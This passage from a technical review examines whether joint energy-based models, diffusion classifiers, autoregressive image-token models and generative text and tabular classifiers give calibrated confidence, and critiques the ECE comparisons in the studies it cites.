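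Grathwohl and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled images. The ordinary classifier reached 78.0% accuracy, and JEM, which also trained on the remaining images without their labels, reached 74.9%. The unlabelled images noticeably improved JEM's calibration but not its accuracy, which surprised the researchers and which they did not explain. Under the classical argument for using unlabelled inputs, accuracy should improve too. The result makes more sense if the generative term mainly limits the model's confidence.

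Nearly all this evidence comes from small photographs. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have tested JEMs almost exclusively on images, although *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) describes their use for calibrated language understanding.

### Instability and the successors

JEMs are hard to train. Grathwohl and colleagues found that their runs regularly diverged. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with unusually high energy, whose gradient was orders of magnitude larger than the others and ruined the weights. When a run diverged, they restarted from a saved copy with a new random seed, lowered the learning rate, or doubled the number of sampling steps to 40. In the experiments of Piland and colleagues, only about half of the JEM runs finished, so published results describe only completed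 runs. Training is also slow, since each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Piland and colleagues needed 85 hours to train a JEM and 7.5 hours to train an ordinary classifier.

Yang and Ji made three changes to the sampler. They started new samples from normal distributions fitted to the images of each class instead of from noise, so the starting images look like blurry averages. They limited how far each pixel can move in one step. They also reused part of the gradient calculation for several small moves, which cut the time per pass through the data from 30 to 20 minutes. The more realistic starting images let them restore batch normalisation, which works poorly when real images and noise have very different statistics.

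Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, added sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it looks for the small change to the weights that most increases the loss, then computes the update using the gradient at the changed weights. This favours flat solutions, in which nearby weights work almost equally well. They also used randomly cropped and padded images only for the classification term, and no longer to train the density.

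| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 4.2% | 72.2% | 4.87% |
| JEM++, accuracy at default settings | 93.5% | 2.35% | 74.5% | 3.3% |
| Flatness-seeking successor, 10 sampling steps | 96.0% | 2.04% | 76.4% | – |

The ordinary classifier of Yang and colleagues reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 81.3% on CIFAR-100. The successor almost closed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 but was still about 5 points behind on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. Its training was also much more stable and could use as few as 5 sampling steps. Larger images need more steps, which has prevented the method from being applied to full-size photographs.

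Yang and colleagues compare their ECE of 2.04% with 5.5% for an ordinary softmax classifier. The 5.5% probably comes from a network without batch normalisation, for which Grathwohl and colleagues measured an error rate of 6.4%. It is very unlikely to come from the classifier with 96.2% accuracy. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its error rate, in this case 3.8%. The comparison therefore reflects accuracy as well as calibration. A model with 96.0% accuracy that was 100% confident in every prediction would have an ECE of 4.0%, and would look better calibrated than this baseline.

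The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because both papers measured how their individual changes affected accuracy and image quality, but not ECE. Sharpness-aware minimisation alone raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy to 97.2% on CIFAR-10. Without that classifier's ECE, we can't tell how much energy-based training contributed to the 2.04%.

### A better density or a restraint on the logits?

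JEM might be better calibrated because it has learned which images are common and is less confident where the training data are sparse. Or the sampling used in training might only keep the logits from growing too large or changing too quickly, in which case the learned density would not be the cause. Comparing likelihoods can't show which explanation is right, because bits per dimension can't be computed for a JEM without the normalizing constant Z.

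Piland and colleagues came closest to a direct test, although their aim was to save computation. They removed the sampler and trained a network on equal parts of cross-entropy and the penalty

‖ ∂E(x)/∂x ‖

calculated at the training images. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign but describes it as favouring small values.) They reasoned that real images should lie in broad regions where the density changes slowly. But the penalty can't teach a network which images are common. An energy that is the same for every image, including pure noise, brings it to zero.

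The networks with this penalty nevertheless had an average ECE of 1.8% on CIFAR-10 and 3.3% on CIFAR-100, with standard errors of 0.8 and 1.7 points. Both averages are clearly lower than with cross-entropy alone. They are also lower than JEM's, though with five networks per method that difference could be due to chance. Training took 15 hours, about a sixth of the time for JEM.

The penalty's effect on confidence follows from the definition of the energy:

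∂E(x)/∂x = − Σ_y p(y | x) ∂f_y(x)/∂x

This is an average of the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. When a prediction is confident, nearly all the weight falls on the largest logit. The penalty then stops that logit from rising steeply near the training images, which limits how far it can exceed the others. It hardly affects the other logits, so it discourages overconfidence but doesn't rule it out. Piland and colleagues do not tabulate accuracy, which weakens the experiment. A strong penalty could make a network both less confident and less accurate, and ECE would not reveal the loss of accuracy.

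A method by Liu and Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, points the same way. They combined log p(y | x) in equal parts with an approximation of log p(x | y):

log p(x | y) ≈ log [ exp f_y(x) / Σ_i exp f_y(x_i) ]

The sum runs over stored results for up to 65,536 other training images x_i, so the method doesn't need a sampler. It rewards a network for giving a picture of a cat a higher cat logit than it gives other training images.

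With ample data and a flexible network, this second term produces a ratio of densities instead of a density. The comparison images come from the training set, so their density is p(x), and the best possible logit is log [p(x | y)/p(x)] plus a constant for each class. By Bayes' rule that ratio equals p(y | x)/p(y), which doesn't contain p(x). Liu and Abbeel found that they had to add JEM's log p(x) term to generate better images, and suggested that their approximation mainly separates categories instead of estimating density.

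Their classifier was still better calibrated on CIFAR-100 than one trained with cross-entropy, according to their plots. It was also more accurate with batch normalisation, at 80.9%, compared with 79.9% for cross-entropy and 78.1% for JEM. Training on the approximation of log p(x | y) alone gave 80.6% on CIFAR-100 and 96.4% on CIFAR-10. So training on p(x | y) doesn't inevitably cause a collapse like JEM's to 30.1%, which came from unknown constants and a rough sampler.

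Yang and colleagues provide a third piece of evidence. As they increased the number of sampling steps from 5 to 20, their model's density became better at separating CIFAR-10 from other datasets, but its calibration became slightly worse. If a better density caused better calibration, the two should have improved together. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the generated images also became less realistic, so the density did not improve by every measure.

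They also cite an explanation for why short sampling might help. A few steps produce images some distance from the real ones, and raising their energy leaves a smooth energy surface around the real data. More steps bring the samples closer to the real images, and training on both makes the surface sharper. Yang and Ji note that this resembles adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. JEMs also resist such alterations better than ordinary classifiers.

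These results suggest that JEM's calibration improves mainly because its training restrains the logits. Two methods that can't learn a density also improved calibration, and a density that was better at detecting unfamiliar images did not improve it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because different methods can reach a low ECE in different ways, and none of these studies changed JEM's density while holding the size and smoothness of its logits fixed.

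### Adjusting the link between classifier and density

If the benefit comes from a restraint, one can also build the restraint into the last layer. Hayashi (2023), in *A Hybrid of Generative and Discriminative Models*, did this with a "Gaussian-coupled softmax layer". A network first turns the image into a list of features z. The layer then holds two models of z. One is a softmax with weights w_c and a bias b_c for each class c. The other gives each class a normal distribution with its own mean μ_c and frequency π_c and a shared covariance matrix Σ. As in linear discriminant analysis, Bayes' rule turns the normal distributions into a softmax with

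weights Σ⁻¹ μ_c and biases log π_c − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c

A prior pulls w_c and b_c towards these values, and the user chooses how strongly. This extends the approach of Bishop and Lasserre to deep networks. A JEM uses the same logits for both purposes, while Hayashi's layer has two sets of parameters that can be closely or loosely matched.

A strong pull restrains the softmax weights much as the class centres do in the flow classifier of Ardizzone and colleagues. But Hayashi's feature network isn't invertible, so the density of the image again has an unknown constant, and training still needs Langevin sampling, the part of JEM that takes the most computation. Hayashi proposes the layer for medical images with few labels, and notes that users can still correct the confidence afterwards, since the method acts only during training.

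### Varying the generative share

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, trained the same network as a JEM 11 times, with a generative share α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The gradients of the generative and classification terms can differ in size by orders of magnitude, which would make a plain weighted average of the terms hard to interpret. The study therefore rescaled the gradient of log p(x) to the length of the classification gradient before weighting the two by α and 1 − α. At α = 0.8, the generative gradient is thus four times as long as the classification gradient.

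The models matched human uncertainty on CIFAR-10H best at this value, although they had learned only from single labels, not from the spread of people's answers. The match was measured by the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities and the human ones. Two separate groups of people score 0.55 nats against each other on this measure.

The main results don't include ECE, and cross-entropy is a proper score, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The study stresses that neither extreme of α was ever best, but this is less informative than it sounds for this benchmark, because at α = 1 the network trains on log p(x) alone, without labels, and its class probabilities can't be expected to match anyone's. The useful comparison is between α = 0.8 and α = 0.

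Even there, less extreme probabilities may explain the difference without a density. Suppose that 20% of people call a blurry picture a dog, and an overconfident classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1%. Those answers add 0.2 × 6.9, or about 1.4 nats, to the picture's cross-entropy. If the classifier gave "dog" 10% instead, they would add only 0.46 nats. Anything that softens extreme probabilities brings this gain, including dividing the discriminative model's logits by a constant. To show that generative training captures ambiguity better, one would have to compare the hybrid with a discriminative model corrected in that way.

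## Are class-conditional image generators calibrated when used as classifiers?

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, can classify well without the classification term that flows and energy-based models need in training. A *class-conditional* diffusion model learns only to produce images of a requested class, but it can also classify an image by testing which class explains it best. On ImageNet, these classifiers now match good discriminative networks in accuracy. Much less is known about their confidence, because most studies record only the top-ranked class.

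### Classifying by removing noise

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time, often in 1,000 steps. It learns to do this from real images with known noise. If x is an image and ε a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the noisy image at level t is

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises from 1 to 1,000. The network receives x_t, t and the class y, and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate.

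Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such networks into classifiers without any further training. Their *diffusion classifier* handles an image as follows:

1. Draw a noise level t and noise ε, and mix the noise with the image.
2. For every class, let the network predict the noise, and record the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².
3. Repeat with new values of t and ε, for example 250 times.
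4. Average the errors for each class and choose the class with the smallest average.

Giving the network the right class should help it separate the image from the noise, but it helps only a little. The error varies greatly from one noise draw to the next, but the difference in error between two classes on the same draw varies much less, so Step 2 tests every class on the same noisy image.

With a text-to-image model, the classes are captions. Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion this way and classified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, although nobody had trained the model for that task. DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, reached 79.1%. On the same photographs, ResNet-50 scored 76.7% and the best vision transformer in the comparison scored 81.2%. The flows that Ardizzone and colleagues trained on the plain joint likelihood did much worse, getting most CIFAR-10 images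 wrong.

### Why the error stands in for a likelihood

A diffusion model could have produced x through many different sequences of noisy images x_1, …, x_T. The density p(x | y) is the total over all of them, which nobody can compute. But one can easily sample the sequences that arise from adding noise to x. Call their distribution q. Since the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms,

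log p(x | y) ≥ E[ log p(x, x_1, …, x_T | y) − log q(x_1, …, x_T | x) ]

where the average runs over sequences drawn from q. The right-hand side splits into one term per denoising step. Nearly every term compares two normal distributions, one for the step that would correctly undo the noise and one for the step that the model takes. If both have the same variance, the penalty for a mismatch is the squared distance between their means, divided by twice the variance. One mean depends on the true noise and the other on the predicted noise, so the distance is proportional to the prediction error:

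log p(x | y) ≥ − E[ Σ_t w_t ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t, y)‖² ] + R_y + C

The weights w_t depend only on the noise level, C is the same for every class, and R_y is a term for the final step that is usually small. Li and colleagues drop R_y, set every weight to 1, and average over the noise levels instead of summing.

The bound falls short of log p(x | y) by an amount that can differ between classes. If the shortfall is 40 nats for "cat" and 37 for "dog", Bayes' rule applied to the bounds understates the odds of "cat" relative to "dog" by a factor of 20. If the weights are also set to 1, the score is no longer guaranteed to lie below the log-likelihood and isn't measured in nats.

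Li and colleagues accept this because it makes the classifier more accurate. When they used the weights of the true bound, DiT's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 74.0%. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) reports a similar comparison with Google's Imagen on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects. Accuracy was 56.1% with equal weights, 62.0% with the weights of the bound, and 68.9% with a hand-made formula that shifts weight away from the lowest noise levels. The best weights therefore depend on the model, but in both cases the most accurate score was not the one closest to the likelihood. This is unsurprising because fine detail makes up most of an image's likelihood.

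### From errors to probabilities

Choosing the smallest error requires no probabilities. To get them, Li and colleagues apply Bayes' rule with equal class frequencies and put the negative average error e_y in place of log p(x | y):

p(y | x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ_k exp(−e_k)

The classifier's confidence depends heavily on how the errors are added up. Imagen's classifier works on images of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. Suppose that the squared error, summed over these numbers and averaged over the noise levels, is 600 for "cat" and 606 for "dog". Programmers often average over the numbers too, while the bound sums over all 1,000 noise levels. All three versions choose "cat", but they give it different probabilities.

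| How the errors are combined | Gap between the classes | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over numbers and noise levels | 0.0005 | 50.01% |
| Summed over numbers, averaged over noise levels | 6 | 99.75% |
| Summed over both | 6,000 | 100% to more than 2,600 decimal places |

Once the weights have been changed, there is no particular reason to prefer any of these, so a user has to set the scale with a temperature τ, replacing each e_y with e_y/τ. In the middle row, τ = 1 gives a confidence of 99.75%, and τ = 4 gives 81.8%. If "cat" is correct for 82% of the images with this gap, τ = 4 is about right, and the NLL on those images averages 0.48, compared with 1.10 at τ = 1.

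*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that changing the temperature does not affect accuracy, because it never changes which class is most probable. But fitting the temperature requires labelled images. A text-to-image model can classify without any labelled examples of the task, and it loses part of that advantage if its user also wants calibrated confidence.

Calibration also depends on the number of noise draws. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, and the gap between their errors averages zero with a standard deviation of 60 from draw to draw. After 25 draws, the average gap has a standard deviation of 12, and the classifier at τ = 1 is more than 99.75% confident on 62% of such images. With 250 draws, the share falls to 11%. A temperature fitted with many draws is therefore too low for the same classifier run with fewer draws.

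Adding up errors over the whole image also gives large objects and backgrounds a large influence on the classification. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared a classifier based on Stable Diffusion with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model that uses the same text encoder. In scenes with several objects, the diffusion classifier was much more easily misled when the wrong caption differed only in a small object, and it lost far more accuracy when the background changed. These results are in tension with Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), who found in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers trained from scratch rely less on misleading cues. The Stable Diffusion results mean that a classifier's confidence in one class over another may reflect parts of the image that have little to do with the label, and no single temperature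 can correct for that.

### What studies have measured

The first strong result with this family of models concerned accuracy. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained one network on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They avoided the bound by replacing the random denoising steps with a differential equation that carries an image smoothly to noise. A change-of-variables formula then gives log p(x | y), as in a normalizing flow. This value is exact in principle, but in practice one term has to be estimated, which they did by averaging over 30 random draws.

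The classifier reached 95.04% accuracy, compared with 95.42% for a Wide ResNet, and a density of 3.11 bits per dimension. The best flow of Fetaya and colleagues reached 84.0% and 3.53. A single model can therefore have both a good density and accurate classifications. The model also assigned lower density to blends of two images than to the originals, on average over 500 pairs, which the flows had failed to do. But an attack that made tiny changes to the pixels still fooled the classifier on all 216 images tested.

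The "NLL" that Zimmermann and colleagues report is the log loss of the image, not of the label. They do not measure calibration or fit a temperature. Their log-likelihoods are in proper units, so Bayes' rule would give definite class probabilities. But as with flows, tiny errors per dimension would change those probabilities a lot, and they found that the random estimate converges very slowly.

In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025), Favero, Saremi and colleagues examined uncertainty on two balanced two-class problems: chest X-rays with or without fluid around the lungs (20,404 images) and skin lesions with or without melanoma (10,212 images). They used a tenth of each set for testing. They trained two diffusion models from scratch, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, and compared these models with seven discriminative networks.

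The method uses 501 noise draws for each image. Each draw counts as one vote for the class with the smaller error. The errors aren't averaged because draws with a lot of noise have large errors that can dominate the average. The majority vote determines the predicted class, and the split of the votes measures the uncertainty.

| | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, accuracy on all images | 85.0% | 94.8% |
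| Stable Diffusion, without the most uncertain 45% | 95% | 100% |
| Best discriminative network, accuracy on all images | 91.6% | 95.9% |

The second row is *selective accuracy*, the accuracy on the images left after the classifier discards those it is least sure of. On the X-rays, the figures imply that accuracy on the discarded images was only about 73% and that they contained about 82% of all errors, so the votes separate easy cases from hard ones.

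But Favero and colleagues don't give selective accuracy for the discriminative networks, which make fewer errors before any images are discarded. The best one on X-rays, a ResNet-50, would also reach 95% accuracy if discarding its least certain 45% of images removed just two-thirds of its errors. The experiment therefore shows that the generative classifier's uncertainty is useful, but doesn't show that it is better than a softmax's.

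Selective accuracy doesn't show calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Favero and colleagues didn't fit a temperature, and they don't report ECE or the NLL of the label. A label's share of the votes also isn't the probability that it is right. In the example with an average gap of 6 and a standard deviation of 60, "cat" wins about 54% of the draws, no matter how many we make, while the softmax at τ = 1 gives it 99.75%. All the votes come from one network with fixed parameters, so they show how much the answer depends on the added noise rather than epistemic uncertainty.

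Clark and Jaini measured calibration itself, using Imagen on CIFAR-100. They compared two kinds of confidence, both adjusted on a small set of held-out images. One was the softmax of the weighted errors with a fitted temperature. The other used the amount of work that the classifier needed. Their algorithm drops a class as soon as a statistical test shows that its error is clearly above the lowest, so an easy image takes few network passes and a hard one takes many. They turned the total number of passes n into a confidence with

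p(the chosen class is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(n/τ − β))

where τ and β are fitted. The number of passes gave fairly well-calibrated confidence and did better on ECE than the errors did, even after temperature scaling. Clark and Jaini blame the noise in the estimated errors.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because the second formula has two fitted numbers. Fitting β in the usual way makes the average confidence equal the accuracy on the held-out images, which alone removes much of the ECE, just as a constant confidence does. A proper score would show whether the number of passes separates right from wrong answers better than the errors do. The method also doesn't estimate how probable the other 99 classes are, and the calibration test covers only Imagen, so it doesn't compare diffusion classifiers with discriminative ones.

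A text model gives some idea of how far off unadjusted scores can be. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses LLaDA-8B, a language model trained to fill in masked words, to decide separately whether each of several labels applies to a text. Before tuning, its scores typically have an ECE between 0.4 and 0.7. A model that gave a probability of 55% to labels that apply 5% of the time would have an ECE of 0.5. These figures don't carry over to images, because the method takes its scores from the network's predictions at the masked positions instead of comparing denoising errors.

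### Exact likelihoods from image tokens

Autoregressive models avoid both the bound and the repeated noise draws. They break an image into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of small visual patterns, and predict each part from the earlier ones. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used a model that describes an image by a series of grids r_1, …, r_K, from coarse to fine, with 680 tokens in all. The score of a class is

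p(x | y) = p(r_1 | y) p(r_2 | r_1, y) … p(r_K | r_1, …, r_{K−1}, y)

All the tokens of a test image are known in advance, so one pass through the network gives every factor for one class.

This likelihood is exact for the tokens but not for the image. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to the image's internal representation, the picture looked the same but 69% of its tokens changed, so they averaged the likelihood over several slightly altered copies. They also fine-tuned the model to raise the likelihood of images under the right label and lower it under wrong ones, which brings back a kind of classification term. To save time, they scored all classes on the coarse grids first and kept only the ten best. The table shows results on 100 ImageNet classes. For the diffusion models, the number of passes follows from the number of draws.

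| Classifier | Accuracy | Network passes per image | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.90% | 1 | 4 |
| Diffusion, 25 draws per class | 86.32% | 2,500 | 286,288 |
| Diffusion, more draws for the best five classes | 90.30% | 3,625 | 415,056 |
| Token model, basic version | 83.30% | 100 | 14,105 |
| Token model with all improvements | 89.32% | 100 short, 19 full | 4,649 |
| Flow matching, 25 draws per class | 50.30% | 2,500 | 296,861 |

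The improved token model needs 1/89 of the computation of the better diffusion classifier and is one percentage point less accurate. It still needs over 1,000 times as much as ResNet-50, which is more accurate than either. The last row shows a newer relative of diffusion that learns the direction from noise to image and can generate images in very few steps. Chen and colleagues found that its predictions have larger errors, which may obscure the small effect of the class.

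As the basic version of the token model grew across four sizes, its images became more realistic, but its classification accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. Chen and colleagues explain that a large model can predict the next tokens well from the earlier ones even when given the wrong class, so the label contributes less to the likelihood as the model grows.

They did not measure calibration. They did compute class probabilities from the summed log-likelihoods, without a temperature, to make heat maps that explain individual decisions. An exact likelihood does not guarantee calibration, because small errors still add up, in this case over 680 tokens.

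Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, used a model that can process image tokens in any order. It classified some images correctly in one order and incorrectly in another. In their first experiment, averaging over 20 orders instead of using a single random one raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.0% to 76.9%. Their largest model reached 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion classifier and 69.7% for a flow-matching classifier of similar size. It ran up to 25 times faster than the diffusion classifier.

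Sudakov and colleagues combine the orders by averaging their log-likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods instead would estimate the model's actual p(x | y), but it classified significantly worse. As with the weights of the diffusion bound, the most accurate score is not the likelihood, so one has to check its scale against data before reading it as a probability. Disagreement between orders could measure uncertainty, much like the votes of Favero and colleagues, but the paper's main comparisons are of accuracy.

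### The cost of a probability for every class

A discriminative network scores all classes in one pass. A diffusion classifier with 250 draws needs 250 passes per class, or 250,000 for an image with 1,000 possible labels. Dropping unlikely classes early greatly reduces the computation. Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify a cat or dog photograph among 37 breeds, but still about 1,000 seconds for an ImageNet photograph with Stable Diffusion. The two-class method of Favero and colleagues takes 3.72 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Clark and Jaini used the same noise for every class and dropped classes early, which cut the computation by a factor of up to 1,000, to some tens of passes per class.

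Dropping unlikely classes early works best when the user wants only the top class. A softmax needs good error estimates for all classes, so Clark and Jaini could not combine their temperature-scaled confidence with early dropping. In Chen and colleagues' token model, most classes are scored only on the coarse grids, and these scores aren't comparable with the full scores of the remaining classes.

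The computation required also limits how precisely anyone can test calibration. Scoring 10,000 ImageNet photographs against every class, with 250 draws per class, would take 2.5 billion passes. Clark and Jaini therefore used test sets of 4,096 images, and the skin-lesion test set of Favero and colleagues has about 1,000. These test sets have too few images to settle small differences in ECE between a diffusion classifier and a softmax network.

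## What do experiments on text and tables show?

For text, a language model computes p(x | y) exactly, using the same chain rule as the token models for images. It predicts each word from the label and all earlier words, and p(x | y) is the product of the probabilities it gives to the words in the text. Each probability comes from a softmax over a fixed vocabulary, so the product has no unknown normalizing constant. To classify a text, one computes p(x | y) for each label and applies Bayes' rule.

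A good language model also avoids the double counting of naive Bayes. Once a film review has used the word "dull", the word "boring" is fairly predictable under either label, so it adds little evidence. But small errors still accumulate. If a model favours the wrong label by 0.02 nats per word, that label's odds are multiplied by 1.7 in a tweet of 27 words and by more than 500 in a review of 314 words.

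*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of classifier, both built from LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word. The discriminative version used a softmax over the labels. It was more accurate on all six full datasets, which had 115,000 to 1.4 million training texts each. On news topics, for example, it scored 92.1%, against 90.7% for the better of two generative versions. With only 5 to 1,000 training texts per class, a generative version was more accurate in almost every case on five of the six datasets. Ng and Jordan had predicted this pattern for much simpler models.

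Generative classifiers were also more accurate when trained on the classes one at a time. Each class has its own language model, so adding a class leaves the others unchanged, and accuracy on the news topics stayed at 90.7%. The discriminative network forgot the earlier classes, and its accuracy fell to 40.5%. Yogatama and colleagues did not measure calibration.

### Text classifiers trained from scratch

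Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers*, repeated the comparison with transformers, the networks behind current language models. They tested five designs:

- An encoder reads the whole text and feeds a summary of it to a softmax over the labels. This is the discriminative classifier.
- A label-first language model computes p(x | y) by the chain rule, with one pass per label.
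- A label-last language model reads the text and then predicts the label as if it were the next word. Its training objective is log p(x) + log p(y | x), the hybrid objective with λ = 1.
- A masked-word model learns to fill in hidden words, and classifies by filling in a hidden label after the text.
- A text diffusion model learns to restore texts from which a random process has removed more and more words.

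The nine datasets contain news, tweets and film reviews. Kasa and colleagues trained networks with 1, 6 and 12 layers on 128 to 4,096 examples and on the full training sets (6,920 to 120,000 texts), using three random seeds. They started every network from scratch so that differences in pretraining could not affect the comparison.

Among the 12-layer models, the label-first and diffusion models classified better than the encoder when trained on few examples, but the masked-word model was best when trained on all the data. The one-layer networks showed a different pattern, in which only the encoder kept improving with more data.

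The ranking on calibration was different. Kasa and colleagues looked most closely at SST-5, a set of film-review sentences graded on five levels from very negative to very positive. The encoder was well calibrated at every training size, while the masked-word model matched it only with plenty of data. With few examples, the 12-layer label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. The diffusion model gave only yes-or-no outputs for each label, so it had no ECE. The calibration errors are plotted but not tabulated, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the differences.

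The encoder may be well calibrated on small training sets only because it has learned little from them. The most common grade in SST-5 makes up 27.2% of the training sentences and 25.3% of the test sentences. A program that ignored the text and always predicted this grade with 27.2% confidence would have an ECE of only 0.019. An encoder that has learned almost nothing from 128 sentences can have a low ECE for the same reason. A generative model that has learned more makes more confident predictions, so its calibration error can be larger. The study doesn't report the NLL or the Brier score, which could show whether this explains the results.

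### Joint training of a pretrained encoder

Most developers build a text classifier by taking an encoder that has already learned from a large amount of text and fine-tuning it on their labelled examples. He, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, added an energy-based term to fine-tuning. JEM's usual sampler changes an image in many tiny steps, which doesn't work for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. The researchers instead used *noise-contrastive estimation*, which trains a network to tell real texts from artificial ones.

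Suppose that there are K artificial texts for every real one, drawn from a known distribution p_N. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text x is real is

p(x) / [ p(x) + K p_N(x) ] = 1 / [ 1 + K exp(−s(x)) ], where s(x) = log [ p(x) / p_N(x) ]

The network outputs s(x), and training maximises the log-probability of the correct label, "real" or "artificial", for each text. With K = 8, the value used in most of the experiments, a text that is twice as probable under the real distribution as under p_N has a 20% chance of being real. If the network learns s(x) correctly, p_N(x) exp(s(x)) is the density of real texts, with no need to compute a normalising constant.

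The artificial texts have to be realistic. When GPT-2, a language model, wrote them freely, the network easily distinguished them from real texts and learned little. He et al. therefore hid 40% of the words in real training texts and had GPT-2 rewrite the texts from the remaining words.

The experiments compare three ways to produce s(x): a separate output on top of the shared encoder, the log-sum-exp of the classifier's logits (as in JEM), and the largest logit. The training loss is the sum of the cross-entropy and the noise-contrastive term. The table gives the average ECE, computed over the probabilities of all classes, on nine test sets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

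| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.102 |
| Joint training, separate output | 0.073 |
| Joint training, largest logit | 0.069 |
| Joint training, log-sum-exp of the logits | 0.063 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, temperature scaling on held-out data | 0.072 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, a correction that combines scaling and binning, on held-out data | 0.052 |

Joint training cost little or no accuracy and needed no held-out labels. It reduced ECE about as much as temperature scaling did.

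Part of the improvement comes from better classification. The largest drop in ECE was on RTE, a task with few examples that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary fine-tuning had an error rate of 27.6% and a nearly equal ECE of 0.279, so it must have been almost fully confident in every answer. The log-sum-exp version lowered the error rate to 20.3% and the ECE to 0.148. If it had remained fully confident, the lower error rate alone would have reduced the ECE to about 0.20, which accounts for more than half of the drop.

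He and colleagues suggest that a model that also learns p(x) can be less confident about unusual inputs. On a set of film reviews, the two versions that use the classifier's logits gave less confident predictions for less probable texts. For one unusual review, the probability of the favoured label fell from 99.4% to 65.5%, while for a more typical one it barely changed. This pattern did not appear on QNLI, a question-answering task, yet all three versions reduced ECE there from 0.043 to 0.016. The version with a separate output also achieved about three quarters of the best version's average improvement, although its density estimate affects the label probabilities only through the shared encoder. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the extra training task, which keeps the encoder from fitting the labels too closely.

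### Four kinds of joint model for tables

Tables are a good test for joint models because a row may have only ten or twenty columns, so the label makes up a much larger part of the data than it does with an image. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt and colleagues compared four families of joint models against separate classifiers and generators on 29 datasets, using five random splits of each. Twenty-four of the datasets have at most 2,000 rows. The other five have 12,330 to 101,766 rows and cover census records, credit card clients, diabetes patients, online shoppers and telescope signals.

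*Energy-based models* get p(y | x) from a softmax. Two of the three versions are JEMs, with one logit per class. The third feeds the label into the network as an extra column and applies a softmax to the negative energies of the row with each possible label. One of the JEMs uses the usual sampler, extended to redraw categorical columns. The other two models use *energy discrepancy*, which compares each real row x with M slightly altered copies x_j and minimises

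log [ w + (1/M) Σ exp( E(x) − E(x_j) ) ]

where w is a small constant that stabilises training. The loss falls when the real row has a lower energy than its copies, so training needs no sampler. On the larger tables, a JEM with four copies per row took 4.4 trillion operations to train, compared with 470 trillion for a JEM with 20 sampling steps.

*Probabilistic circuits* build the joint distribution from simple one-column distributions. Product units multiply distributions over separate groups of columns, and sum units take weighted averages of distributions over the same columns. Both operations keep the total probability at one, so the circuit gives an exact p(x, y) without an unknown constant. Dividing p(x, y) by its sum over all labels gives p(y | x).

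*Diffusion models* classify a row by comparing its denoising error under each label, as they do with images. The study used two such models, TabDiff and TabSyn, with 250 noise draws per row and a temperature fitted on validation data.

*Tabular foundation models* such as TabPFN and TabICL are transformers trained once on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives the model a labelled table and some new rows, and it outputs label probabilities for those rows in a single pass, without further training. To generate a row, the model predicts one column at a time, each from the ones before it, with the label last.

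### Calibration on small and large tables

The table gives results for the 24 small datasets. The plain network has the same hidden layers as the energy-based models but is trained only with cross-entropy loss. The study uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and TabFM, a foundation model, only as classifiers. All figures are averages over the middle half of the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
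|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 82.2% | 0.146 | 1.523 |
| JEM, energy discrepancy | 82.9% | 0.121 | 0.858 |
| JEM, usual sampler | 83.2% | 0.077 | 0.493 |
| Energy-based model with the label as a column | 82.0% | 0.068 | 0.504 |
| Probabilistic circuit | 78.4% | 0.078 | 0.489 |
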